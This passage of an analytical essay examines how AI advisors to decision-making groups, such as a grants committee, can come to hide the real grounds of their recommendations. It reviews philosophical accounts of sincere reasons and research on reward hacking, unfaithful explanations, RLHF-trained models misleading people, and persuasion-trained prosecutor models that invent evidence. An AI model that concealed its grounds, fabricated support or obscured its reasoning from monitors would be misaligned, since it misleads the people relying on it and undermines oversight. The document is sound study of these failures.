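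Babic and colleagues would also object to choosing reasons by their popularity. They point out that a whole population can agree on a practice and still be wrong, as with slavery. A committee's approval therefore cannot turn a consideration into a normative reason. If an operator picks the reason that most members will accept, and it happens to be a good one, that is partly luck. Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should write justifications at all, as the advisor in the grants example does, because weighing competing values seems to them a human task.

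### What members do with a stated reason

In practice, group members are short of time and use an advisor's rationale partly as evidence about the advisor. The argument from soundness treats the rationale only as reasoning that they can inspect and accept or reject on its own.

One use is to decide how far to trust the advice. When a careful advisor singles out the novelty of a method, a member who is no specialist takes this as a sign that the method is unusually new. How strong a sign it is depends on when the advisor brings up novelty. Suppose specialists would call half of the submitted methods outstandingly new, and a faithful advisor praises the novelty of 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The chance that a praised method is outstanding is

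0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose that somebody selects rationales to please a committee that likes novelty, so that the advisor praises 95% of the outstanding methods and 85% of the others. The chance falls to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

These figures are invented, but they show how a member can be misled even when every sentence she reads is true. Novelty comes in degrees, and most methods have something new to praise. If she doesn't know about the selection, she will keep treating the praise as an 80% signal when it is hardly better than a coin toss.

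A grants committee seldom has correct answers to check an advisor's record against, so it has to rely more on the advisor's reasons. This weakens the reply, which a defender of justifiability would make, that trust should come from the advisor's record. Trust based on a record works much better for paracetamol, because clinical trials compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

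Members also use reasons to spot bias. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly and openly, except that it marks down any patient who drives a red sports car. People who learned this would trust it less. They conclude that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. But the example also supports explaining systems, because the loss of trust is deserved and can happen only if somebody finds out about the car. An advisor that hid this penalty by giving each rejected patient a respectable medical reason would keep everyone's trust.

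The political theory paper *Motive Matters* makes a related point about people. It describes someone who opposes affirmative action because they dislike Black people, and who would otherwise oppose it less strongly or not at all. Such a person may have respectable arguments, since reasonable people disagree about the policy. But the paper suggests that reasonable people disagree "for good reasons, not merely with good reasons". Asking whether this person would oppose the policy as strongly without the dislike is a counterfactual test.

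People can find some biases without knowing the grounds for any decision. In another example from Babic and colleagues, fifty young, healthy Black patients are all placed behind fifty older, sicker white patients in the queue for an organ. Anyone can see that something may be wrong without looking inside the algorithm. A funder could likewise review a year of recommendations and notice that nearly every successful applicant had held grants before. Such checks are useful, but they require many decisions and someone who suspects which feature to count. A committee with one decision to make this afternoon has neither. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge that even the comparison with appeal courts has an exception, since an appeal court will want to know if the trial judge took a bribe.

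Members also use the advisor's stated reasons to predict what it will recommend in the next case. If they wrongly believe novelty decided this award, they may encourage a first-time applicant with an equally new method to apply next year, and the advisor will then recommend against her. Babic and colleagues discuss a similar problem, using an example in which officials promise to treat the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak and then switch halfway to the poorest. They think the officials should at least be open about the switch and explain it. An advisor that looks for the most welcome reason in every case may switch its stated standard every time without announcing the change.

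### What theories of deliberation would permit

John Rawls argued that when citizens decide fundamental political questions, they should offer one another reasons that all of them could accept as free and equal people, whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) applies it to judges, government officials and candidates for office, and only where constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake. A grants committee falls well outside that scope, but its members face a smaller version of the same problem, since they have to decide together despite different values. Rawls also directly addressed arguing from other people's premises.

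Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture. A secular citizen might argue to a religious one that her own faith, properly understood, supports religious toleration. Rawls allowed this and thought it could strengthen public reason, provided the conjecture was "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain his intentions openly and state that he does not assert the premises himself. Both versions of the grants advice make the same argument, but only the labelled one meets this condition.

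Rawls's view of officials who offer reasons other than their own motives is less clear. His principle of legitimacy requires officials to sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and to reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. An official who backs a bill to further her career could satisfy this principle if she also thinks the public reasons for the bill are sufficient. But Rawls also wrote that under the ideal of public reason, officials "act from" it and explain their reasons for supporting a position. On that stricter reading, the career-minded official would not meet the ideal.

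The grants advisor fails even the lenient version. It would have rejected the same proposal without the past grants, so novelty was not sufficient by its own standards. Anyone with access to the model could check this by deleting the past grants and running it again. If it still recommended the proposal, but stopped doing so when an established method replaced the new one, then novelty was enough without the grants, even if it made no difference when they were included. Citing novelty would then be considerably more defensible, though it would still be wrong to call it the reason for the advice.

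Rawls argued that public justification needs a basis that everyone can share, and that giving reasons to "particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered" does not provide one. He was writing about a whole society's institutions, but a similar problem can arise in a committee. An advisor that writes to one member about novelty and to another about the budget may win a majority in which no two people voted for the same reason. Committees often reach such majorities without an advisor, but members who compromise among themselves at least hear what the others care about.

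*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008), by Micah Schwartzman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, treats sincerity and candour as separate concepts. In ordinary terms, a sincere speaker believes what she says, while a candid one also does not hold back what her listeners would want to know. A profile, *Micah J. Schwartzman*, describes him as defending both, together with truthfulness, as crucial to the integrity of politics and law. When the advisor mentions only the modest budget, it could pass as sincere because it says nothing it would have to take back, but it withholds the reason that three members would have wanted to discuss.

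Schwartzman's article develops Rawls's idea of conjecture and defends it against the charge of insincerity and against doubts about an outsider's authority to say what someone else's beliefs imply. An AI advisor invites the same doubts, because it may have only a paragraph of notes on what each member cares about and may have misunderstood them. A member who sees the label knows that the advisor is guessing at her principles and can correct it, which she would otherwise have no prompt to do.

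The table applies these positions to the six versions of the advice. The verdicts are inferences, because none of these writers discussed advice to a grants committee.

| Version of the advice | Babic and colleagues: does it justify the award? | Rawls: is it acceptable public argument? | Schwartzman: is it sincere and candid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ground in plainer words | Only if the ground is a good reason | Yes, if it is sufficient and others could reasonably accept it | Both |
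| One real ground out of several | Yes, if it is enough by itself | Yes, if the speaker sincerely thinks it is enough | Sincere, but not candid if an important ground is missing |
| Borrowed reason | Possibly, but it does not explain the recommendation | Only on the lenient reading, and only if it is sufficient | Not candid, and insincere if it claims to explain the recommendation |
| Members' premises, labelled | Yes, if the premises are sound | Yes, as conjecture | Sincere, and candid if the real ground is given too |
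| Members' premises, unlabelled | Less well, because it misleads | No | Neither |
| Invented support | No | No | Neither, if the speaker knows it is invented |

Sincerity is an awkward standard for an AI model, because it seems to require beliefs that match the words. Two other proposals may fit better. Carey, in *Public Reason*, argues for what the subtitle calls "Honesty, Not Sincerity". An advisor that labels its argument as resting on other people's premises could be honest in this sense, whether or not it believes anything. Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, separates expressive sincerity from what he calls discursive integrity, and argues that debates about politics should not neglect the second. In that spirit, a committee can test whether the advisor stands by its stated reason later, without settling whether the model has a mind.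 If the advisor praised novelty in March, it should give weight to novelty in June, including when the new method belongs to an applicant with no grants.

### Whether hypocrisy can do some good

Some political theorists are less worried about insincere argument. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". As ArgLab, a research group on argumentation in Lisbon, summarises the idea, even people with purely selfish concerns may have to replace the language of self-interest with that of impartial argument. This can change what they ask for as well as how they ask. A party that wants an advantage has to find a general principle that supports it or drop the demand. Once the party has appealed to a principle in public, its opponents can cite that principle against it.

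In an earlier article on how countries write constitutions, Elster gave many examples of the pattern. Large parties argue for majority voting on the grounds that it produces stable governments, and small parties argue for proportional representation on the grounds that it is more democratic. But he did not conclude that all such arguments are insincere. When Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the electoral law for Czechoslovakia after the fall of communism, a majority system would have let their movement sweep the elections, but they chose a proportional one so that other groups, including the communists, would have seats. An appeal to principle is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as this one did.

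Elster also found that public debate has drawbacks. The French constituent assembly of 1789 debated in public. Its speakers always argued in terms of the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, which allowed hard bargaining but also some exceptionally good discussion, because delegates could change their minds without losing face. He recommended that committees meet in private and full assemblies in public.

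Elster was describing the effects of hypocrisy, not setting a rule for when it is allowed. At most, his account gives grounds for tolerating a borrowed reason, or an unlabelled argument from the audience's premises, when others can hold the speaker to it. It does not defend invented support. The benefit also depends on conditions that an AI advisor may not meet. If the operator has already settled on the recommendation and only wants a rationale for it, the search for an acceptable reason doesn't change who gets the money. The search would have some civilising effect if the operator dropped every recommendation for which the advisor could find no honest argument that the committee would accept. An advisor also won't feel embarrassed when someone quotes its earlier rationale, so it can appeal to a different principle each time unless somebody keeps the earlier advice and compares it with the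 new.

Elster's strongest point against relying on hypocrisy is that self-serving appeals to the public interest depend on genuine ones. If the public interest never moved anyone, no one would gain from invoking it. Borrowed reasons depend on faithful ones in the same way. "Because the method is new" persuades the committee partly because, in its experience, people who give such reasons usually mean them. The more often advisors borrow their reasons, the less a committee can learn from any reason, including a faithful one.

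## Why rewarding acceptance can separate reasons from grounds

Nobody has to ask an advisor for borrowed reasons. If an operator simply keeps the rationales that a committee is most likely to accept, an advisor that is usually open about its grounds can end up hiding them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Somebody scores each rationale by how the deciders respond to it, or by how a reward model predicts they will respond.
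2. Whoever gives the score sees the text of the rationale but not the grounds of the recommendation.
3. Some grounds are unwelcome, so the deciders agree less often when a rationale mentions them.
4. The advisor sometimes makes the same recommendation in a rationale that leaves the unwelcome ground out.

If all four hold, rationales that leave out the unwelcome ground score higher on average. Best-of-N selection then keeps them, and training makes the advisor write more of them. In the grants example, the scorer cannot tell from "fund this, the method is new" whether novelty or past grants led to the recommendation. Leaving out the past grants therefore does not lower the score, while mentioning them could lose three votes. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns high scores in a way the people who set the reward did not want.

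### How selection multiplies an occasional omission

In the earlier example of best-of-N selection, one draft in twenty left out the past grants, and keeping the best of 16 gave the committee such a draft 56% of the time. If 20% of drafts leave them out, and these always score higher than the rest, the figure is

1 − 0.8^16 = 97%

With only four drafts it is already 59%.

The size of the distortion depends on how often a draft that leaves out the past grants beats one that includes them. Suppose the operator samples only two drafts. Both leave out the past grants 4% of the time, and exactly one does so 32% of the time. If the draft without them always wins, the committee receives such a draft 36% of the time. If it wins three times in four, the figure is 28%, and if it wins half the time, the figure is 20%, the same as with no selection. A committee that only mildly dislikes a ground therefore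 causes a smaller distortion, although sampling more drafts would increase it.

Preference training uses the same scores to change the model itself. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses, making the higher-scoring one more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. One way to build a pair is to sample ten responses and take those with the highest and lowest scores. On the same assumptions, 89% of pairs (1 − 0.8^10) have a higher-scoring response that leaves out the past grants and a lower-scoring one that mentions them. In nearly all the other pairs, both responses mention the past grants because all ten samples did, so the pair doesn't train the model to mention them or leave them out.

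Training also makes the omission harder to discover. An auditor who asks for the discarded drafts after best-of-N selection will find that most of them mention the past grants. After enough preference training, the auditor could sample 16 new drafts and find that none mention the grants.

### Tests with an answer key and a stereotype

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested the argument in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, using two settings where they controlled the unwelcome ground. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

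In the first setting, Math Book, the model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems, two with worked solutions, and an instruction not to use the solutions. One of the solved problems is the one the model has to answer. In the second setting, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. A typical sentence is about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

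The forbidden cue is the solution in Math Book and the profession in BiasQA. Ferreira and colleagues measured how much the model relied on it by running each question again with the solution replaced by one to an unrelated problem, or the profession by a neutral word such as "person". A second language model read each explanation and recorded whether the first model acknowledged using the cue. If the model comes to rely on the cue more without acknowledging it correspondingly more often, its explanations are probably becoming less faithful.

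They scored the responses with two reward models that other researchers had trained on general preference data. As the argument requires, the larger model gave correct answers to the algebra problems lower scores on average when they admitted using the solutions than when they did not.

The table gives the best-of-N results with the larger reward model.

| | One draft, no cue | One draft, with cue | Best of 16, no cue | Best of 16, with cue |
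|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 56.4% | 75.2% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: cue acknowledged | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 49.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotype acknowledged | 9.8% | 23.3% | 8.1% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% while acknowledgment fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. These changes support the argument less than they appear to. Much of the rise in accuracy occurred because the reward model can often recognise a correct answer, and selection improved accuracy even more when the solution was missing. The part of the accuracy that depended on the solution shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0. The fall in acknowledgment amounts to two or three of the 254 test problems, which is within the variation between runs. The model hardly ever admitted using the solutions even before selection,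 so there were few admissions to remove.

BiasQA is better evidence that selection can increase reliance on a forbidden cue. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the profession was included but barely changed it otherwise, so the reward model evidently favoured answers that the profession had influenced. Acknowledgment rose by less than half as much, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Under the simple version of the argument, it should have fallen, and it did fall with the smaller reward model, to 20.1%. The acknowledgment figures are less certain than those for Math Book, because the language model that looked for acknowledgments agreed with the researchers' reading in only 79% of a sample of BiasQA responses, compared with 95% in Math Book. Its errors were mostly finding acknowledgments that were not there.

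For preference training, Ferreira and colleagues built pairs from the best and worst of ten responses. They counted each response as unfaithful if it gave the correct or stereotyped answer without acknowledging the cue, and the model no longer gave that answer when the cue was missing. This count includes some chance changes, since almost any edit to a prompt can alter an answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question and took the majority answer. After training with the larger reward model, the unfaithful share rose from 27.2% to 33.9% in Math Book and from 14.1% to 25.0% in BiasQA. With the smaller reward model, it rose in Math Book but fell to 9.8% in BiasQA. The effect therefore depends on which responses a particular reward model scores highly.

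Tests on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave broadly similar results. Both models are far weaker than those a committee would use in late 2026, and both cues are artificial. The prompts also stated what the model should not use, whereas a grants committee may never have written down that some of its members object to past grants.

Two studies from 2026 found related effects of preference training in other models, though neither repeated the experiment. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared published versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training. After preference training, the model followed planted hints less often, but it was also less likely to acknowledge the hints it did follow. Before this training, its written reasoning often reached the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and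 described switching to the hinted answer. Afterward, the model tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of faithfulness, which is whether a summary reports what a document says. They gave models documents whose main claim contradicted what the models had learned. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation, the open model Tulu 3 70B summarised 90.9% of these documents faithfully before preference training and 36.3% after it. The share of summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that only hedged it stayed below 5%. The reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on these subjects and in 97.4% on matters of opinion. It penalised silent changes less on sensitive subjects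 but did not favour them overall, so a simple preference for such changes cannot explain the result.

### Showing the scorer what the answer depended on

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model evidence about the grounds. For each response, they sample another from the same prompt without the cue. If the two answers differ, they add a first-person sentence to the first response, before scoring, stating that the model used the cue. A grants operator could do the same by removing past grants from the prompt and running the advisor again. If the recommendation changed, the operator would add "I relied on past grants" to the end of the original rationale before scoring, whatever the advisor had written.

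The simpler of the two rules tested adds the sentence whenever the answers with and without the cue differ. The stricter rule adds it only when the cue favours the answer given with it but not the answer given without it. Under best-of-16 selection with the larger reward model, the stricter rule reduced accuracy in Math Book from 93.6% to 87.5% and stereotyped answers in BiasQA from 72.4% to 57.5%, removing 41% and 71%, respectively, of the difference that the cue had made. The simpler rule removed only 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the remedy worked because it picked out the responses that depended on the cue.

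Under the stricter rule, the committee would still not read more honest rationales. Acknowledgment was 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA, almost the same as without the remedy. One likely explanation is that the extra sentence goes on every response that relied on the cue, including those that had already admitted it. Hiding the cue no longer raises the reward, but neither does admitting it, so the safest choice is a response that didn't need the cue. Preference training worked better in BiasQA, where the simpler rule cut the unfaithful share of majority answers from 25.0% to 7.5% and raised acknowledgment from 7.2% to 19.0%. In Math Book, neither rule changed the unfaithful share by more than about one and a half points.

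Discouraging an advisor from relying on a ground makes sense when the ground is an answer key or a stereotype, but past grants may be a good guide to which projects succeed. An operator who discouraged their use would teach the advisor to abandon a useful criterion because three committee members dislike it. It might be better for the advisor to state the criterion and let the committee argue about it.

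The remedy also requires the operator to know in advance which ground to look for and to remove it cleanly from the application. Applying the stricter rule requires knowing which answer the cue favours, which is easy with an answer key but much harder with a funding decision. In a preliminary test on programming questions, models trained with the stricter rule depended less on a supplied solution in three of four comparisons, but their acknowledgment rates were about the same.

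A more direct approach is to reward disclosure itself. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer and omitted it when it had not. A model therefore gains nothing by mentioning every insertion. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Both models tested had only 8 billion parameters, and what they learned from one kind of insertion transferred poorly to the other.

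Cheah and colleagues also found that predicting an influence and stating it are separate skills. Models trained only to predict which insertions would change their answers became good at it but still left those influences out of their explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt will affect their own behaviour can also do this for planted hints that were not part of the training. An advisor with this skill could tell a committee that it would have rejected the proposal without the past grants, but somebody would have to ask it.

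### Where the argument fails

The argument does not apply when the reward depends on something other than the deciders' response, as in the training by Cheah and colleagues. An operator who shows the committee the first draft, rather than scoring several and picking one, avoids best-of-N selection but not the effects of earlier training. Most developers reward a mixture of qualities, and training on people's approval does not always harm faithfulness. Cheah and colleagues cite work by McMillan and colleagues (2025) in which such training improved faithfulness in specific settings. Some researchers have tried rewarding a model for how far it changes readers' beliefs, and the argument fits that reward more closely than it fits a reward for general approval.

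The premise that the scorer cannot see the grounds is harder to avoid. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a reward model given only the generated text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A committee has the same difficulty, even if it checks every factual claim.

A partial exception arises when a model can use a ground only by working through it in writing. Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, either a simple hint that stated an answer or a complex one that required calculation. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without acknowledging it. With complex hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without acknowledging it dropped to near the chance level for most models. A committee that could read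 the reasoning trace might therefore notice an advisor applying a complicated scoring formula, but it could not count on noticing the influence of a famous university, which needs no calculation. Traces also become less reliable once developers reward them. Dhoot and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor that reads its trace can make the reasoning obscure while the unwanted behaviour continues.

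An advisor has nothing to gain by hiding its grounds if the group welcomes them. When Ferreira and colleagues removed the instruction about the math book from the prompt, correct answers scored highly whether or not they disclosed that the solutions had been used. A committee that values past grants would favour drafts that cite them. But it would favour those drafts just as much if past grants had played no part in the recommendation, so its approval would not make the stated reasons faithful.

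It is also unclear how much current models hide unwelcome grounds in ordinary use. Mayne and colleagues tested which changes to a case made explanations most misleading. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations misled every predictor about 1.4 times as often if the person's education changed as when it did not, and about 1.25 times as often for occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly reflect models' difficulty describing how they use the most relevant features, not concealment of social bias. This is evidence against hiding as the main cause of unfaithful explanations in general. It is weaker evidence about an advisor whose operator selects rationales for a committee with known dislikes, because nobody in that experiment was rewarding omissions.

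The argument also holds only if some drafts omit the ground but keep the recommendation. If every draft mentions past grants, best-of-N selection cannot pick one that leaves them out. If the drafts disagree about which project to fund, the highest-scoring one may recommend another project for reasons that are both popular and real. Selection then changes the advice instead of hiding the ground for it. An operator can prevent this disagreement by fixing the recommendation in advance and asking only for the most acceptable case for it. Some deciders may also value candour enough to prefer a draft that admits an awkward ground, and selection would then favour disclosure.

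### When people judge answers they cannot check

An earlier and better-known experiment tested the related claim that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The story model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether its answer was right, and ten minutes to judge a program.

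Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. After one version of the training, the share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The story model had made up evidence even before training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and in one case included statistics. It also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a proxy for approval, the models misled people far less often.

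Later work casts doubt on how well this represents ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, so it could score arguments only on how they sounded. The training program also cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. With the newer model and shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had done so in their rerun of the original set-up. They did not repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, and they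 still think it plausible that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that it withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long document, and that many developers cut text short in training. This defence fits committees better than it fits a well-funded AI company, because a panel member with forty applications and one afternoon is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story.

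More time would help that member catch false claims and wrong answers, which is what Wen and colleagues measured, but it would not show her the advisor's grounds.

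## What models do when they are trained to persuade

A rater may approve of an answer simply because she already agreed with it, so the general approval that most of the experiments above rewarded is only a rough stand-in for persuasion. In persuasion training, the reward is the change in a receiver's belief, and a receiver who already agrees has almost nothing to give. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used this reward:

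r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f

Here μ₀ is the probability the receiver assigns to the claim before the conversation, and μ₃ is the probability it assigns after the model's third and last message. The small term r_f rewards the model for setting out its reasoning and argument in the required format. If the receiver's belief rises from 10% to 80%, the model's reward is 0.7 plus r_f. The reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or how the model changed the receiver's belief.

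### A model prosecutor and a model juror

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a game from the records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into items of evidence, such as one witness's statement, and gave a prosecutor the task of raising the court's belief that the defendant is guilty.

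Wei and colleagues used 1,221 of these trials, 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor was a small open Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It received the charge and all the evidence, and sent three messages to a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The juror received the charge and the messages but not the evidence, and after each message it gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50%. A stubborn one started at 10%, with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

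The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented. The juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor wanted a conviction and might withhold evidence, but added that any evidence it revealed was always true. A juror that believed an invented exhibit was therefore following its instructions. Real jurors have no such guarantee, and they also hear from the defence. A busy committee that assumes somebody has checked the advisor's facts is more like the model juror than a real one.

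Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points on average, and the larger one raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. The juror ended at about 96% certainty on average across the test cases, which leaves little room for its certainty to differ between weak and strong cases.

Invented evidence increased at the same time. Against the stubborn juror, the prosecutors made up about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. The smaller model invented evidence in nearly 100% of games when it trained against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% when it trained against the neutral one. The model evidently had more to gain from making things up when the audience was harder to persuade.

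In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor began mostly with real evidence, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed in a back room. The juror moved from 10% to 45% and objected that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. The prosecutor noted in its reasoning trace what the juror wanted, and its second message described two exhibits that were not in the evidence. One was a message in a defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from the pub where the men had met, although no such technology existed in any year that the court records cover. An advisor that reads a committee's objections before it writes again could learn in the same way exactly which fact is missing.

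Wei and colleagues checked 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies to see which ones the reward favoured. They classed 11 as misaligned, including inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what probability to believe. They then measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a larger change in belief, after controlling for the strength of the case, the prompt and the model. Those three misaligned strategies had some of the strongest associations, but so did some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. Honest methods could therefore earn reward too, but the reward gave the model no reason to prefer them.

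After their training as prosecutors, both models also invented substantially more facts in conversations that were not part of that training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one conversation, the model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and it is told whether the house is large or quiet and whether it has a garage, a basement or a backyard. In another, it plays a nutritionist advising a patient about energy levels. Diet advice has little in common with a theft trial, so the models had learned something more general than how to win convictions.

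The counts warrant some caution because the model that played the juror also did the auditing, though in a separate role and with access to the evidence. Doctoral students reviewed its audit verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but none of those games involved the models that invented six claims a game. They came from untrained prosecutors and from prosecutors that had been penalized for misconduct. The prosecutors were also small models, though a model with 14 billion parameters behaved similarly.

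The juror was also a single model, with no fellow jurors who might have asked why nobody had mentioned the handwritten note before. The kind of juror also affects what a prosecutor learns. Cheng and colleagues trained other small models to persuade jurors that weighed evidence in different ways, including some that clung to their first impressions. These models later changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on an ideally rational juror. Training against a real jury could therefore teach a model different tactics, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people would.

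### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model presents a claim that it recognises is missing from the evidence, and hallucination when it doesn't recognise that it has made the claim up. The distinction affects the remedy, because telling a model to be honest will not stop it from making up claims that it cannot recognise as made up.

To separate the two, they collected 100 invented claims from each prosecutor at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the version of the prosecutor from each stage whether each claim was true. One version of the question gave the model only the case and its evidence. The other returned the model to the trial just before it made the claim, and had the judge interrupt to ask for a truthful answer for the court record. One claim came from the 1804 case of Francis Smith, who was charged with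 murdering a man in white clothes during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The prosecutor had said that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night.

Claims that the models invented late in training were easier to recognise as inventions than early ones, which suggests that the inventions had become more blatant. Yet the late models were worse than the early ones at recognising the same inventions. All the models made more mistakes when they considered a claim as prosecutors again than when they considered it outside the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that the inventions come from both deception and hallucination.

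The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks because every claim in this test was false. A model would have made more mistakes if it had become more likely to answer "true" to anything that helped the prosecution, even if it could still recognise false claims just as well. A model acting as prosecutor may also be keeping up the deception when it says during the trial that a claim it made up is true.

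In a second, more informative experiment, Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors extra training in telling real evidence from invented evidence. The inventions averaged fewer than 10 words and the real items about 33, so a model could have succeeded by rejecting anything short. To prevent this, they added real items with one detail changed and real items that had been reworded. The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting inventions, but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Penalising misconduct reduced it without making the models much better at spotting inventions. A model's ability to recognise an invention was therefore largely unrelated to whether it used one.

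When a claim surprises a committee member, she might ask the advisor whether it is in the file. These results suggest that she could put little trust in the answer of an advisor trained this way, especially if she asks in the same conversation, so she would do better to check the file herself.

### Penalties for misleading the juror

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model which strategies it may not use. Wei and colleagues listed and defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and marked the 11 forbidden ones. Before any persuasion training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller prosecutor and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning the prosecutors on clean examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 45% and 16%. Once persuasion training began, the models quickly went back to the forbidden strategies, although those fine-tuned on the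 clean examples remained somewhat better behaved.

In one game, a horse-dealer named Harvey was accused of assaulting an attorney. The prosecutor listed the rules it would follow in its reasoning trace, including "No false claims or misrepresentation". In the same trace, it planned to introduce a threatening letter that did not exist, and it then quoted from the letter in its argument to the juror.

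What did work was changing the reward:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f − 0.3 · (number of misaligned strategies used)

Using one forbidden strategy now cancels a 30-point gain in the juror's belief. After 200 steps with this reward, the number of misaligned strategies fell by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the larger. But the prosecutors' effect on the stubborn juror grew by only 27% and 26%. Without the penalty or the list of rules in the prompt, it had grown by about 76% and 132% in half as many steps.

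Combining the penalty with the clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance. Misaligned strategies fell by 72% and 61%, while the effect on the juror grew by 31% and 49%. This put the small models roughly level with GPT-5.5 on the two measures combined.

Most of the improvement came from using fewer coercive strategies, such as dictating what the juror should believe. Distorting and inventing evidence were harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one witness incurs no further penalty for inventing a second.

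In the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor with the combined training relied on the constable's discovery and the defendants' denials. The juror's belief in their guilt rose to 35% after the first message and 82% after the second, when the juror voted to convict. The honest argument worked in this case, but it took longer.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, who designed the house and nutrition conversations, had earlier penalised the result of deception instead of the method. They measured how much further the listener's beliefs about the house were from the facts after the conversation than before it. Of the five measures they compared, this one agreed best with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was. A small Llama model trained to lower this score got 0.11, compared with 0.49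 for the standard version. Success at the seller's task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though they do not regard this as a significant sacrifice.

Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations, with no reinforcement learning, lowered the deception score to 0.25 and left success at 0.52. Training can apparently remove some deception with almost no loss of success, but trying to remove the rest lowers success more.

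A penalty on false beliefs could in principle cover borrowed reasons too, but it would be harder to apply. The listener's false beliefs about the house are easy to score because the experimenter knows whether it has a garage. To penalise a committee's false beliefs about why the advisor recommended a project, someone would first have to establish the advisor's actual reasons.

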